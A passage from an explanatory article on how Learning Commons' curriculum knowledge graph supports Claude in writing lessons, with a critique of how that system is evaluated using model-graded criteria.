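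Coverage depends on the subject. According to Learning Commons' *Curriculum alignment*, standards are broken down into skills for maths in every grade, but for English only from kindergarten to Grade 2. The order in which pupils learn those skills is available only for maths. A history teacher can get the official wording of a standard, but Claude has to work out from its own knowledge what pupils need to learn first.

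The graph can also describe lessons from a published course, such as Illustrative Mathematics, though access to this data is restricted. Learning Commons gives the example of a fractions worksheet that meets the state standard but uses a different diagram or vocabulary from the lesson it is meant to support. The state standard is too general to reveal this mismatch, but looking up the lesson itself could prevent it.

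Learning Commons evaluates the output by having a language model mark each lesson as pass or fail on a list of criteria for teaching, rigour, format and support for pupils. It compares the results with an earlier baseline so developers can see whether a change has made anything worse. This is good practice for improving a product, but Learning Commons' description of the process includes no scores, no check of the model's marks against teachers' judgements, and no comparison of Claude with and without the graph.

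Such a comparison would need to replace some of the current criteria. One requires the lesson to quote the standard word for word. Claude can copy the wording from the graph, but without the graph it would have to recall the text from training. The version with the graph would almost certainly do better on that criterion, even if its lessons were no more accurate or useful. Ratings from teachers who did not know which version they were reading would be a fairer test.
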